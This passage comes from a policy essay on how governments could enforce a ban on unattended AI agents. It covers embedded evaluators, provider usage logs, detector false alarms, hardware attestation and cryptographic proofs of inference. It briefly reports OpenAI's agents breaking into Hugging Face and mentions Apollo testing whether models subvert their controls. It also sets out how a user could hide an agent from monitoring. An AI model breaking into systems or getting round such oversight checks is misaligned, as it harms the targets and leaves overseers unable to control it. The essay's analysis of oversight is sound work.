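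| Agency before release | The model's behaviour, and its weights if they use probes | Unreleased abilities, or the whole model if the weights leak |
| Match with the released model | Fingerprints of the weights | Almost nothing |

Even a FLOP total can be a trade secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. But source code would reveal more to a rival than the total would, because it would show how to use that much compute well.

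### Outsiders inside the companies

AI companies already give outsiders some of this access. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it worked from internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

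In October, Anthropic began giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk assessors have. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can redact some details, and METR may dispute the redactions in public. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says instead that Anthropic can remove these from what METR publishes. If NDTV is right, the arrangement already makes the distinction a narrow ban would need, because METR can inspect the company without seeing its customers' data.

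UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors at the largest banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because banks don't choose their examiners. Anthropic's other evaluators also work under tighter limits than METR does. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has a narrow assignment and needs permission to publish.

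A separate METR investigation, which began before Anthropic's September promise, better shows what deep access can reveal. Over eleven weeks, its staff interviewed employees and studied internal data, including results for unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they were also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. An inspector with only FLOP totals would have missed the change.

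The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defending the redactions on the grounds that explaining the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. A government inspector could read the evidence without publishing it, but would then know how Anthropic achieved the speed-up and might later work for a competitor.

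Outsiders with this much access can at least contradict the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November. METR will examine its largest reinforcement-learning run, including samples of the model's attempts and copies of the model saved during training. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for signs that models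 subvert the controls on them. They will see relevant code, data, rewards and the reasoning that models wrote during training, which is much of what an inspector of training tasks would need.

A dishonest company could exploit the gaps in this access. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to freely, and can withhold material for reasons of security or intellectual property, though not just because it is unfavourable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Few employees may know of a lie about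 a training run, and a list of approved employees could exclude them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. It is also too early to judge the results, because Transluce's six weeks can't end before late December 2026 and Apollo's four months can't end before mid-March 2027. By the start of December 2026, outsiders had carried out one deep investigation at Anthropic and had started or agreed to several more at both companies, but none of the outsiders had the power to stop a training run.

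### Safety cases and audit laws

A ban could make inspection easier by requiring the company to show that it complies. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Companies in other safety-critical industries already write them. For an autonomy ban, the developer might have to argue that its scorers don't reward the model for skipping approval, that determined testers couldn't make the model work alone for more than a day, and that its monitors would notice if an employee made it do so. Inspectors would then look for flaws in the argument instead of searching the whole company for violations, although they would still need the code and data behind each claim.

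OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities appear as models improve and the arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. By 18 November it reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. OpenAI's own advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. For now this is a form of self-regulation, because nobody outside OpenAI has to approve the decisions.

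Illinois and California have laws on outside audits, which matter because the embedded evaluators are there by invitation. How useful these laws are for an autonomy ban depends on what the auditor may examine. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. An auditor could check those statements from documents without seeing a scorer or a transcript, but would need to see both to certify that a training run didn't teach forbidden autonomy.

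### What inspection at the developer misses

Even if the inspectors get everything they ask for, passing the model the contractor uses would permit both Tuesday's supervised help and Wednesday's unattended night of work, and failing it would deny him both.

The developer could train the model to stop and ask for permission, but the contractor's scaffolding could automatically approve every request. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, expects people to take the human out of the loop once the human adds nothing, because doing so gives them a competitive advantage. A narrow ban therefore works only if it forbids the ability to act autonomously, even in products that most people use under supervision.

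Tests show only the capabilities that testers manage to draw out. Inspectors who used only the standard harness on ARC-AGI-3 would have badly underestimated GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no team can find everything internet users will find after release, and that regulators or companies should set thresholds that account for this. That would mean refusing some models that had passed every test.

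A test just before release can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a dangerous model internally long before selling it, and that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development than the final tests. To catch such problems, inspectors have to follow training and internal use as they happen, so they need to be stationed at the company permanently rather than visit occasionally.

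Other people can also change a model after it passes inspection. Inspectors would therefore have to visit Cursor too, and any other company that turns someone else's open-weight model into an agent. Inspectors could try fine-tuning each open-weight model before its release and judge the result. But if every strong model failed that test, the rule would amount to a ban on releasing strong open-weight models, and it would not affect models people had already downloaded. A developer that keeps its weights private has more control, because customers can fine-tune the model only through its own service.

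*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds a similar weakness in the European Union's AI Act. The Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. But an agent's risks depend on the tools and settings that other people give it, and responsibility for it is spread among the model's developer, the company that builds the agent and whoever runs it. The paper concludes that occasional oversight and disclosures by the developer aren't enough.

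Within these limits, inspecting developers keeps the number of inspected parties small. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, which comes to roughly 28 person-weeks. Inspecting ten companies that thoroughly four times a year would take about 1,100 person-weeks, or some 25 inspectors. MIRI's compute cap would involve far more parties, but most of them would only have to account for their chips. The ten developers would have to show inspectors their source code, training data and sometimes weights, and let them question staff.

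## Identity checks and usage logs at companies that run models

The contractor used the same model for his supervised work on Tuesday and his unattended job on Wednesday night, so inspecting the company that trained it wouldn't distinguish the two. But every request from both days went through an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own computers for customers. The provider may be the model's developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or a cloud company such as Google or Amazon. If its records showed which customers left their agents unattended, a government could enforce an autonomy ban at the provider without visiting the customers.

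### From chip rentals to agents

Know-your-customer rules require banks to verify who their customers are and keep records of them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar duties for companies that rent out AI chips. At the time, American cloud companies did not have to check who was renting, so a Chinese firm that couldn't legally buy advanced chips could use them remotely.

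The checks would apply only to customers approaching a compute threshold. Egan and Heim suggested setting it at about the amount used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. These customers would name their directors and anyone who controlled the company or owned at least a quarter of it, and describe in general terms what they planned to use the compute for. The cloud company would check the names against government registers and report high-risk customers.

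A cloud provider wouldn't need to see a customer's code or data to measure how much compute the customer uses, because it already bills by the chip-hour. An H100 chip running at half speed performs 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to about 5.6 million chip-hours. Egan and Heim expected their threshold to apply to only a handful of models.

The proposal leaves out inference, and a compute threshold of this kind would be useless for finding unattended agents. The contractor's 2,000 actions took about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, not counting the compute used to process input. He could repeat that night's work 2.5 million times before reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

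*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses three ways for governments and others to learn where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. An agent identifier is a label on an agent's outputs that shows a bank or website that it is dealing with an agent, and perhaps whose. Real-time monitoring software checks an agent's activity as it happens and can stop it. Activity logs record what went into and came out of the agent, for investigators to read later. All three can be light or very intrusive. The paper presents them as options to study and does not call for governments to adopt them immediately.

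The law has mostly regulated training. Ansari compared the European Union's compute threshold, the revoked American one and Britain's voluntary code, and found that none imposes any duty on inference. Providers largely devised their current checks themselves, for billing, security and stopping abuse.

### What a provider would do

To enforce an autonomy ban, a provider would have to turn these checks into a procedure with five steps.

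| Step | What the provider holds | What it can prove | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the customer | Names, owners, payment details | Who is responsible for the account | Who or what is using it |
| Record metadata | Times, number and length of requests | When and how much the customer used the model | What the work was |
| Look for unattended use | A score for each session | That the pattern resembles an agent working alone | Whether a person was watching |
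| Read content | Instructions, answers, results of actions | What the model was asked to do | Whether a person approved it |
| Report or suspend | A case file | That the provider acted | Whether it acted against the right customer |

The first step is only partly in place. Ansari finds that the large providers identify their account holders and can trace requests to them, but do less checking than know-your-customer rules require. Anthropic's privacy policy, for example, provides for collecting identity documents and biometric data only in certain circumstances.

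Even a perfect identity check would identify only the provider's direct customer, which is often a software company that builds the model into a product and sells it to firms like the bookkeeper's. Reed and colleagues point out that developers don't know how people will use their models, and that nobody in the supply chain has complete information. The government could make each software company check its own customers, but then many small businesses would have to keep identity records.

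Providers already collect a lot of metadata. According to Ansari, the four large ones he reviewed all count the text going in and out of the model, with separate counts for hidden reasoning and reused text. The count of reused text might help to find agents. An agent's scaffolding sends the whole record of the job with each request, so a provider that stores recently processed text will keep seeing the same long opening with a little new material at the end, which suggests a single continuing job. But a shop's chatbot produces a similar pattern, because every customer's conversation starts with the same long instructions.

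Metadata can also reveal more than a customer expects. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports that agents leave recognisable patterns in the size and timing of encrypted messages, so an eavesdropper may learn something about what the agents are doing without decrypting anything. A provider has the same information and can link it to the customer's name.

### How long providers keep the logs

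A usage log is a record of requests to a model, and may contain metadata, content or both. According to provider documents that Ansari archived in May 2026, OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Customers with OpenAI's approval could have their content left out of these logs, and OpenAI also offered a zero-retention option. Google kept such logs for 90 days by default and for 60 days for certain advanced models. The 60-day period applied to some Claude models that Google hosts for Anthropic, regardless of how long Anthropic itself kept data. A customer who chose a developer for its privacy terms could therefore still have their requests logged by the cloud company.

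Keeping logs for only thirty days may not be enough to enforce an autonomy ban. If an agent had been working alone for two months, the log would no longer show how it started. A user can also stop an agent and give its notes to a new one. Chan and colleagues say that investigators may then need to combine the logs of both agents, and that logs may have to be kept for a significant time after the agents stop running.

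Chan and colleagues point out that real-time monitoring doesn't require stored logs, so a ban may be compatible with zero retention. A messaging service can automatically delete a harmful message without keeping the conversation. Similarly, a provider could block a request that uses a forbidden tool without keeping a record of it.

A limit on unattended work is harder to enforce this way because no single request breaks it. The provider has to keep some record of earlier requests, though perhaps only a running count. It could store "412 actions since the last sign of a person" and discard the text. This would expose very little, but nobody could check the count if the customer disputed it.

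### Telling whether a person was watching

A provider's metadata might show 2,000 requests from one account between ten at night and six in the morning, or about one every 14 seconds. The account could belong to a contractor who left an agent running while asleep, a firm whose night-shift employee approves each of an agent's actions, or an insurer using the model without tools to summarise 2,000 letters, one per request. A ban on unattended agents would prohibit only the contractor's use, but the metadata could be the same in all three cases.

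A provider that reads the content can rule out the insurer, because its requests contain letters and the responses are summaries. The provider still can't distinguish the contractor from the firm with the night shift. In both cases the model proposes an action and the next request contains the result. The firm's employee clicks to approve in the scaffolding, a program that runs on the firm's own computer and doesn't need to report the click to the provider. The government could require such programs to report each approval, but the contractor's program could add "approved" to every request automatically.

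An autonomy ban is hard to enforce at inference providers mainly because an inspector who read every word that passed through the provider still couldn't prove that nobody approved the model's actions. To prove that, the inspector would have to examine the program and its settings on the customer's computer.

Some websites have a related problem because they want to admit agents but keep out simple scripts. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, observe that a service generally has access to a client's actions but not to the computation behind them. They recorded 720 visits to a test shopping site by twelve people, six script set-ups and three kinds of agent. Four statistical classifiers used 40 features, such as clicks, timing and browser details, to identify the type of visitor, and were right 95.8% of the time on average.

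An inference provider would probably be worse at telling agents from people. When a program connects directly to a service instead of using a browser, the service receives only web requests, without mouse movements or scrolling. Xu and Li don't trust the timing of requests because it is easy to alter. It also isn't clear whether short or long gaps should indicate an agent. In their test, the typical gap between requests was 3.2 seconds for an agent and 0.6 seconds for a person, whose browser may send several requests for one page.

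In one test of clients, eight language models answered 96.5% of the reading questions correctly, while two simple scripts answered 21% and 4%. To enforce an autonomy ban, a provider needs a test that a person can pass and a model can't, so reading questions won't work.

Suppose the provider could find a suitable test, such as a fingerprint reader on the user's computer. If it required someone to pass the test every half hour, the night-shift employee would pass and the contractor's agent would stop until morning, without the provider having to read anything.

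Testing whether a person is present seems the most promising way to enforce a ban without reading content, but it would also stop the insurer's harmless job unless the provider exempted it. Someone could pass the test and then leave the model running unattended, and more frequent tests would irritate honest users. Xu and Li expect the same trade-off with their own test, and note that people already pay others to solve the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Passing would also prove only that someone was there, not that they read what they approved.

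Another option is to require agents to run on the provider's machines. OpenAI already offers a hosted environment in which an agent can use files, a command line and stored data. The other three providers in Ansari's review mostly leave customers to set up their own. A provider that hosted the agent could record every action, and could also record every approval if it controlled the approval button. But it would be holding the customer's files and running the customer's software, so hosting would make the ban more intrusive as well as easier to enforce.

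### Searching for a hundred sessions among a hundred million

Most detectors make mistakes, and even a very low error rate causes trouble when violations are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that people run 100 million agent sessions a day, 100 of which break the law, and that a detector catches 99% of the prohibited sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the lawful ones.

Suppose a provider runs 100 million sessions a day, 100 of them prohibited, and uses a detector that catches 99% of prohibited sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of lawful ones. Each day it would flag 99 prohibited sessions and about 100,000 lawful ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be correct. If each alarm took five minutes to review, the provider would need more than a thousand reviewers working eight-hour days, and they would spend nearly all their time reading the sessions of customers who had done nothing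 wrong. A firm that ran 20 sessions every working day could expect about five false alarms a year.

The result depends heavily on how much the law forbids:

| Prohibited sessions a day | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 100,000 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 990,000 | 99,000 | 91% |

The last row might describe a ban on all unattended work. Even a million violations a day could be too low, since experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval in more than 40% of sessions. Most alarms would then be correct, because huge numbers of customers would be breaking the rule. But the provider would get over a million alarms a day, many of them about people like the contractor, who only wanted some software fixed by morning.

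A false-alarm rate of 0.1% may also be optimistic. In Xu and Li's test, two of the four classifiers mistook about 13% of script visits for agents. The best one made no mistakes in 600 visits, of which 384 came from people or scripts. If those 384 visits were independent, the rule of thumb used earlier for safety tests shows with 95% confidence only that the false-alarm rate is below about 3/384, or 0.8%. At 0.8%, the provider would get 800,000 false alarms a day. The visits weren't really independent, because the classifiers had already seen the same scripts and agents on other shopping tasks. Xu and Li also didn't test whether a classifier can tell if a person is watching the agent, which is a different task from telling an agent from a script.

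A second program could check the 100,099 flagged sessions. If it were as accurate as the first detector and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, it would flag 98 prohibited sessions and about 100 lawful ones, which a few reviewers could handle. But two programs examining the same metadata would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second would have to examine something new, most likely the content. No person would have to read that content, and the provider might keep it encrypted or see only totals, but customers would still have to accept that software was searching their work.

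A very narrow ban would make more difference. Suppose the law forbade only unattended sessions longer than a week, and 10,000 of the 100 million daily sessions were that long, including all 100 prohibited ones. The provider could ignore the rest, and the same detector would raise about 10 false alarms a day, which seems manageable.

This works only if customers don't split long jobs into short ones and the provider can tell which requests belong to the same session. Anthropic can't do that reliably for its customers' own agents. A narrow ban would therefore be practical to enforce against people who forget the rules or don't take them seriously, but much less so against people who plan to break them.

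### What happens after an alarm

In the first example, a provider that suspends every flagged account interrupts about a thousand legitimate sessions for each real violation. It could start with a milder response. Under its published procedure, Anthropic first slows a customer's access, then suspends it, and finally ends it. Chan and colleagues suggest pausing an unusual action until the user explicitly approves it, as a bank holds a suspicious payment, and letting the user ask for a human review.

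For the bookkeeper, a pause means clicking a button in the morning, but it could be costly for a firm whose agent was halfway through moving its customer records to a new system. Providers would therefore have good reason to make their detectors flag less, and a government that wanted to prevent this would need to inspect the detectors' settings.

If the provider has to report cases to the government, officials will also see some of the content. Chan and colleagues would limit officials to the least detail they need. Statistics or records without names might be enough for most purposes. To see a named customer's records, officials would have to show a compelling need, get approval from an independent adjudicator, or both.

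One concern is that governments or providers could use agent monitoring to watch people. If an agent handles someone's shopping, correspondence and accounts, its log is a record of that person's life, and all of it passes through one company. Ansari thinks monitoring individual queries is legally closer to intercepting communications than to financial reporting, and says it is unresolved whether existing privacy law would allow as much monitoring as enforcement needs.

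### How chip-rental checks compare

Identity checks on large chip rentals avoid most of these problems.

| | Large chip rentals | Unattended use of models |
|---|---|---|
| Parties covered | The few customers near the threshold | Every customer who could run an agent |
| What the company reads | Ownership papers and chip-hours | Metadata for everyone, content for those it flags |
| How often | At the start, and when use grows | Continuously |
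| Unrelated matters exposed | Owners' home addresses, an outline of the project | Whatever the agent was working on |

According to Caputo, one advantage of rules based on large training runs is that they burden big companies, which can best bear it, and leave users alone. An autonomy ban enforced through the companies that run models would burden users, including the great majority who never broke the law.

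Egan and Heim admit that rental checks also have a weakness: a cloud company can't easily verify what a customer says the chips are for, especially since some cloud companies deliberately offer computing that they can't look into. Egan and Heim suggest checking the type of cluster and its wiring instead. A compute cap makes checking easier because the cloud company doesn't need to know what the chips did if the customer's total stays below the cap.

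Customers can try to evade either kind of check by splitting their business among several accounts or companies. Bank customers did this when banks had to report transactions above $10,000, and Egan and Heim expect customers who rent chips to do the same. But a large training run is awkward to split across many sites.

An agent's work is much easier to split among providers, because its scaffolding can send the job's record to a different provider for each action. Each provider would see only a few unremarkable requests. To reconstruct the job, competing companies would have to pool records of what their customers were doing. Egan and Heim warn that American competition law might restrict companies from sharing information even about chip rentals, where they would exchange little more than names and quantities.

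### Checks that depend on a willing provider

In a review of technical feasibility, Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use. He found that 15 already have a commercial foundation, meaning that at least one major provider runs something a regulator could build on. These include usage counts, account identification, rate limits, content filters, restrictions on tools and the power to suspend a customer. A second person independently rated seven of the 20, agreed with Ansari on five and was slightly more cautious about the other two.

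Checks that companies built for commercial reasons don't necessarily work against someone trying to defeat them. Ansari judged 13 of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user, and three against a user with the resources of a state. This is roughly what one would expect of tools that companies designed to stop ordinary abuse, and it might be good enough for the contractor.

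Seventeen of the 20 measures were inadequate against a state that runs the models itself, and the other three offered only partial protection: secure hardware that confirms which software is running, cryptographic signatures on an agent's tool calls, and rate limits. A state with its own data centre can switch off the filters, falsify the logs and refuse to suspend its own access. Inspectors enforcing a compute cap would also face an uncooperative state, but they could at least look for the data centre.

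## Checking compliance without reading private data

A provider today has to read what an agent did to find out whether it worked unattended, and even then the provider may not be able to tell. Several methods could let an inspector learn that a machine followed a rule without seeing its work. If they succeed, an autonomy ban would lose much of its disadvantage, because customers' logs could stay private.

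### Hardware that reports which program ran

Some chips can run a program in memory that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. When the program starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote inspector can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of an approved program. This procedure, called attestation, shows anyone who trusts the manufacturer which program started, without revealing anything about the data it processed.

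Using attestation no longer slows AI models much. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, timed AI models on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips, with confidential computing on and off. With it on, well-configured inference ran 1–3% slower. Training ran 10–13% slower, entirely because the hardware had to encrypt the data the chips sent each other. Badly configured software ran 30–40% slower. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection holds. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that responses took about 21–30% longer on a single H100, an older chip.

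Ansari rates attested inference as near-term, meaning it needs two or three years of integration work. None of the four large providers he reviewed offers it through its ordinary service. He attributes this to product decisions rather than missing technology.

In his review of hardware, Ansari is more cautious about using attestation to police the chips' owner, which he thinks still requires research. A cloud customer wants protection from a company that has good commercial reasons to cooperate, while a regulator would want it from a company that can take the chip into a laboratory. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, an earlier security feature of Intel's processors, and some attacks on such features need only measurements of a chip's timing or power use.

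### Cryptographic proofs of a computation

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chipmaker. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that works roughly like this:

1. The provider publishes a commitment, which is a fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them.
2. The model answers a request.
3. The provider's software expresses the calculation as a huge set of equations and condenses them into a short proof that they all hold.
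4. Anyone who has the commitment, the request and the reply can check the proof.

Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that one possible use Anthropic lists for the system is helping regulators who require providers to serve only approved models.

The table compares FlashProve with Sable, another prototype from the same month. The FlashProve figures come mainly from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), and the Sable figures from Solberg's *Sable* (2026). A token is a word or part of a word.

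| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active per token | 32 billion weights |
| Chip time, compared with ordinary inference | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check that proof | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
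| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |
| Covers random choice of words | No | Yes |

The two costs aren't strictly comparable, because each team used its own baseline. Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, but estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. Sable therefore suits auditors of open-weight models.

This overhead is high but has fallen quickly. Infobae reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model that FlashProve used. At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve needs about nine seconds, though the two systems may have run on different hardware. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) tested another older system, zkLLM, on a much smaller model and measured its overhead at 341 times ordinary inference.

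Ansari's estimate that cryptographic proofs need perhaps five to ten years of research predates both prototypes. It still seems right for proving every reply, but a provider could prove a random sample instead. If a proof takes 94 times as much chip time as the reply, proving one reply in 1,000 adds about 9%. If the provider secretly used a forbidden model for 1% of its replies, an inspector who demanded proofs of 300 random replies would have a 95% chance of catching it. The provider would have to publish a fingerprint of every reply before learning which ones the inspector wanted. Sampling would almost certainly miss a single forbidden job among millions of replies.

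Both prototypes prove the computation of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Ordinary inference rounds intermediate results, and the rounding can change with how the provider groups requests. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's top-ranked token at every position. A provider would therefore have to serve customers the whole-number model. This may be tolerable, since two of Solberg's whole-number models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests.

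In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to prove ordinary inference instead, including random word choice and hidden instructions. Most of the tests used small models, and the argument that the proofs leak nothing is incomplete. Proofs that take less computation can reveal more. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes about 12 milliseconds to check, but each proof discloses some of the model's weights.

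### Software that releases only totals or alarms

An inspector can't answer every question by checking whether a calculation was correct. To learn how many customers leave agents alone overnight, for example, an inspector could rely on software at the provider to read the logs, label each session and report only a total. Anthropic used a similar method to study its customers' agents. Claude read the actions, and the public saw only percentages. The main burden is running a second model over every session, and providers already run filters of this kind for their own purposes.

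Totals can still expose a customer if the group is small, so the software has to suppress small groups. Totals also hide rare violations. The detector in the earlier example would flag about 100,000 sessions on a day with no violations and about 100,100 on a day with 100 violations, but the count would vary by a few hundred by chance alone. A regulator could use the totals to see whether unattended work had doubled, but to catch violators it would need to know which customers were flagged, and nearly all of them would be innocent.

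A total also proves little by itself, because the provider could run the software on only half the logs. Attestation could show the inspector that the agreed software ran, but not that the provider gave it all the logs.

### Inspection inside a sealed facility

Another way to check a computation is to repeat it somewhere that neither side can steal from. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes that rival states build a shared data centre that both have examined and install special-purpose monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres. A company's machines would record encrypted snapshots of their work. The shared facility would decrypt a random sample, run that work again and disclose only whether the results matched.

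Repeating 1% of the work adds about 1% to the computing bill, plus the cost of building and guarding the facility. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't verify rules about data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing "a tall order", and notes that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Relying on physical access would let a treaty start sooner, but it would expose more of what the sealed facility is meant to keep private.

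Baker and colleagues combine such methods into six layers, each meant to be able to verify compliance on its own. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that tap the cables between chips, and sensors such as power meters, backed by re-running part of the declared work. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until research and infrastructure improve substantially. The human layers could provide some assurance with little preparation, but they protect secrets less well because they work by persuading employees to talk or by spying on them.

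### An approved model and at most 100 unattended steps

Suppose the law lets providers run only approved models, and lets an agent take at most 100 actions before a person has to touch a fingerprint reader. A provider could show that it complies as follows:

1. The provider and the inspector agree on a program that loads only approved weights, counts each agent's actions, and stops at 100 until someone touches the reader.
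2. The provider's chips attest that they are running this program.
3. The program signs its record of each job, including the count, and rejects a record that someone has altered. Ansari found that two large providers already sign parts of a model's record. Anthropic can recognise its model's reasoning when a customer sends it back, and one of Google's models refuses to continue if a required signature is missing.
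4. The inspector checks a random sample of replies with cryptographic proofs or in a sealed facility.
5. The inspector compares the attested chips with a register of all the provider's chips, to make sure that no others are running something else.

Nobody reads an invoice, and the contractor's overnight agent stops at its hundredth action. Attestation would add about two minutes to the job's 67 minutes of chip time. Proving every reply at FlashProve's ratio would raise that 67 minutes to three to four and a half days, even if FlashProve could handle such long records.

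But the contractor can avoid the count by not telling the provider that he is running an agent. His program describes the state of the billing system and sends an ordinary question about what a good programmer would type next. It enters the answer into the live system, reads the result and sends another question. The provider's program receives 2,000 questions and counts no actions. The agent works all night even though every attestation, signature and proof is correct. The provider could count each reply as an action, but that would also stop the insurer's letters.

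An inspector can't prove what a customer's own software did with the model's outputs unless the customer's computer has secure hardware that runs only approved scaffolding. Data such as invoices would stay private, but the customer could no longer connect programs he wrote himself to the model, so a professional programmer might prefer to let an inspector read his logs.

### The same tools help a compute cap

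A limit on training compute suits these methods well because it is a number that applies to declared machines. An attested program could add up the operations in a training run and report only whether the total stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty would have inspectors read a developer's code and data, but a sealed facility might check both and report only whether the developer complied. Compliance with an ownership cap can be checked without these methods.

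Training is harder to check than inference in some respects. Attestation slows training more, and Asad and Grunseid tested only one machine, whereas a large run needs thousands of chips across many machines. Cryptographic proofs of training are less developed. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates that, for a model with 13 billion weights, proving the operations it covers takes about 131 seconds for 512 tokens. At that rate, one chip would need more than 100,000 years to cover the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1, so inspectors could check only samples.

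But a compute cap doesn't have the problem of the contractor's laptop, because nothing a customer does later changes how many operations the training run took. The autonomy ban also depends on the chip register in step 5, so an inspector who wanted to enforce the ban without reading private data would first have to do much of the work of enforcing a compute cap.

Legislators would also have to put an autonomy ban into terms a machine can check. A chip can't measure "meaningful human oversight", so somebody would have to replace it with a test such as a touch on a fingerprint reader every 100 actions, and the proof would then show only that someone had touched the reader.

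### What would vindicate the optimists

The strongest argument for these methods is that an AI system could eventually do the inspecting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a model trusted by both sides could examine sensitive material and release only its conclusion, though this would need favourable developments in AI. Such a model could apply even a vague rule by reading the customer's scaffolding, approvals and emails together, much as a human inspector would. It would run on secure hardware and keep nothing afterwards. The government would learn only whether each customer complied, which is less than a chip register contains.

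Customers would still have to let a government-approved program read everything, and a government could use the same equipment to check whether someone had criticised a minister. Attestation might let customers verify what the program is checking for.

A public trial could test the optimistic case. A provider would serve customers who used their own scaffolding, while a well-funded team hid a few hundred unattended jobs among a million lawful sessions, using tricks like the contractor's disguised questions. Inspectors would receive only verdicts. If they caught nearly all the hidden jobs with only a handful of false alarms, and a second team couldn't reconstruct any customer's work from the verdicts, an autonomy ban on models run by providers might expose no more than a compute cap does. The 2026 demonstrations were much narrower. They tested whether a known model produced a particular text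 and how much the protection slows a machine down.

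## Models run on privately owned hardware

A provider can count an agent's actions or suspend its owner's account only if the agent depends on the provider's servers. The contractor could avoid that dependence by downloading an open-weight model and running it on his own computer. His scaffolding would then send its requests to another program on the same machine. He would have no account to suspend, and his own software would keep the only log, which he could delete. The agent would still leave traces wherever it acted, such as at the firm's bank, but the bank couldn't see the model or its instructions.

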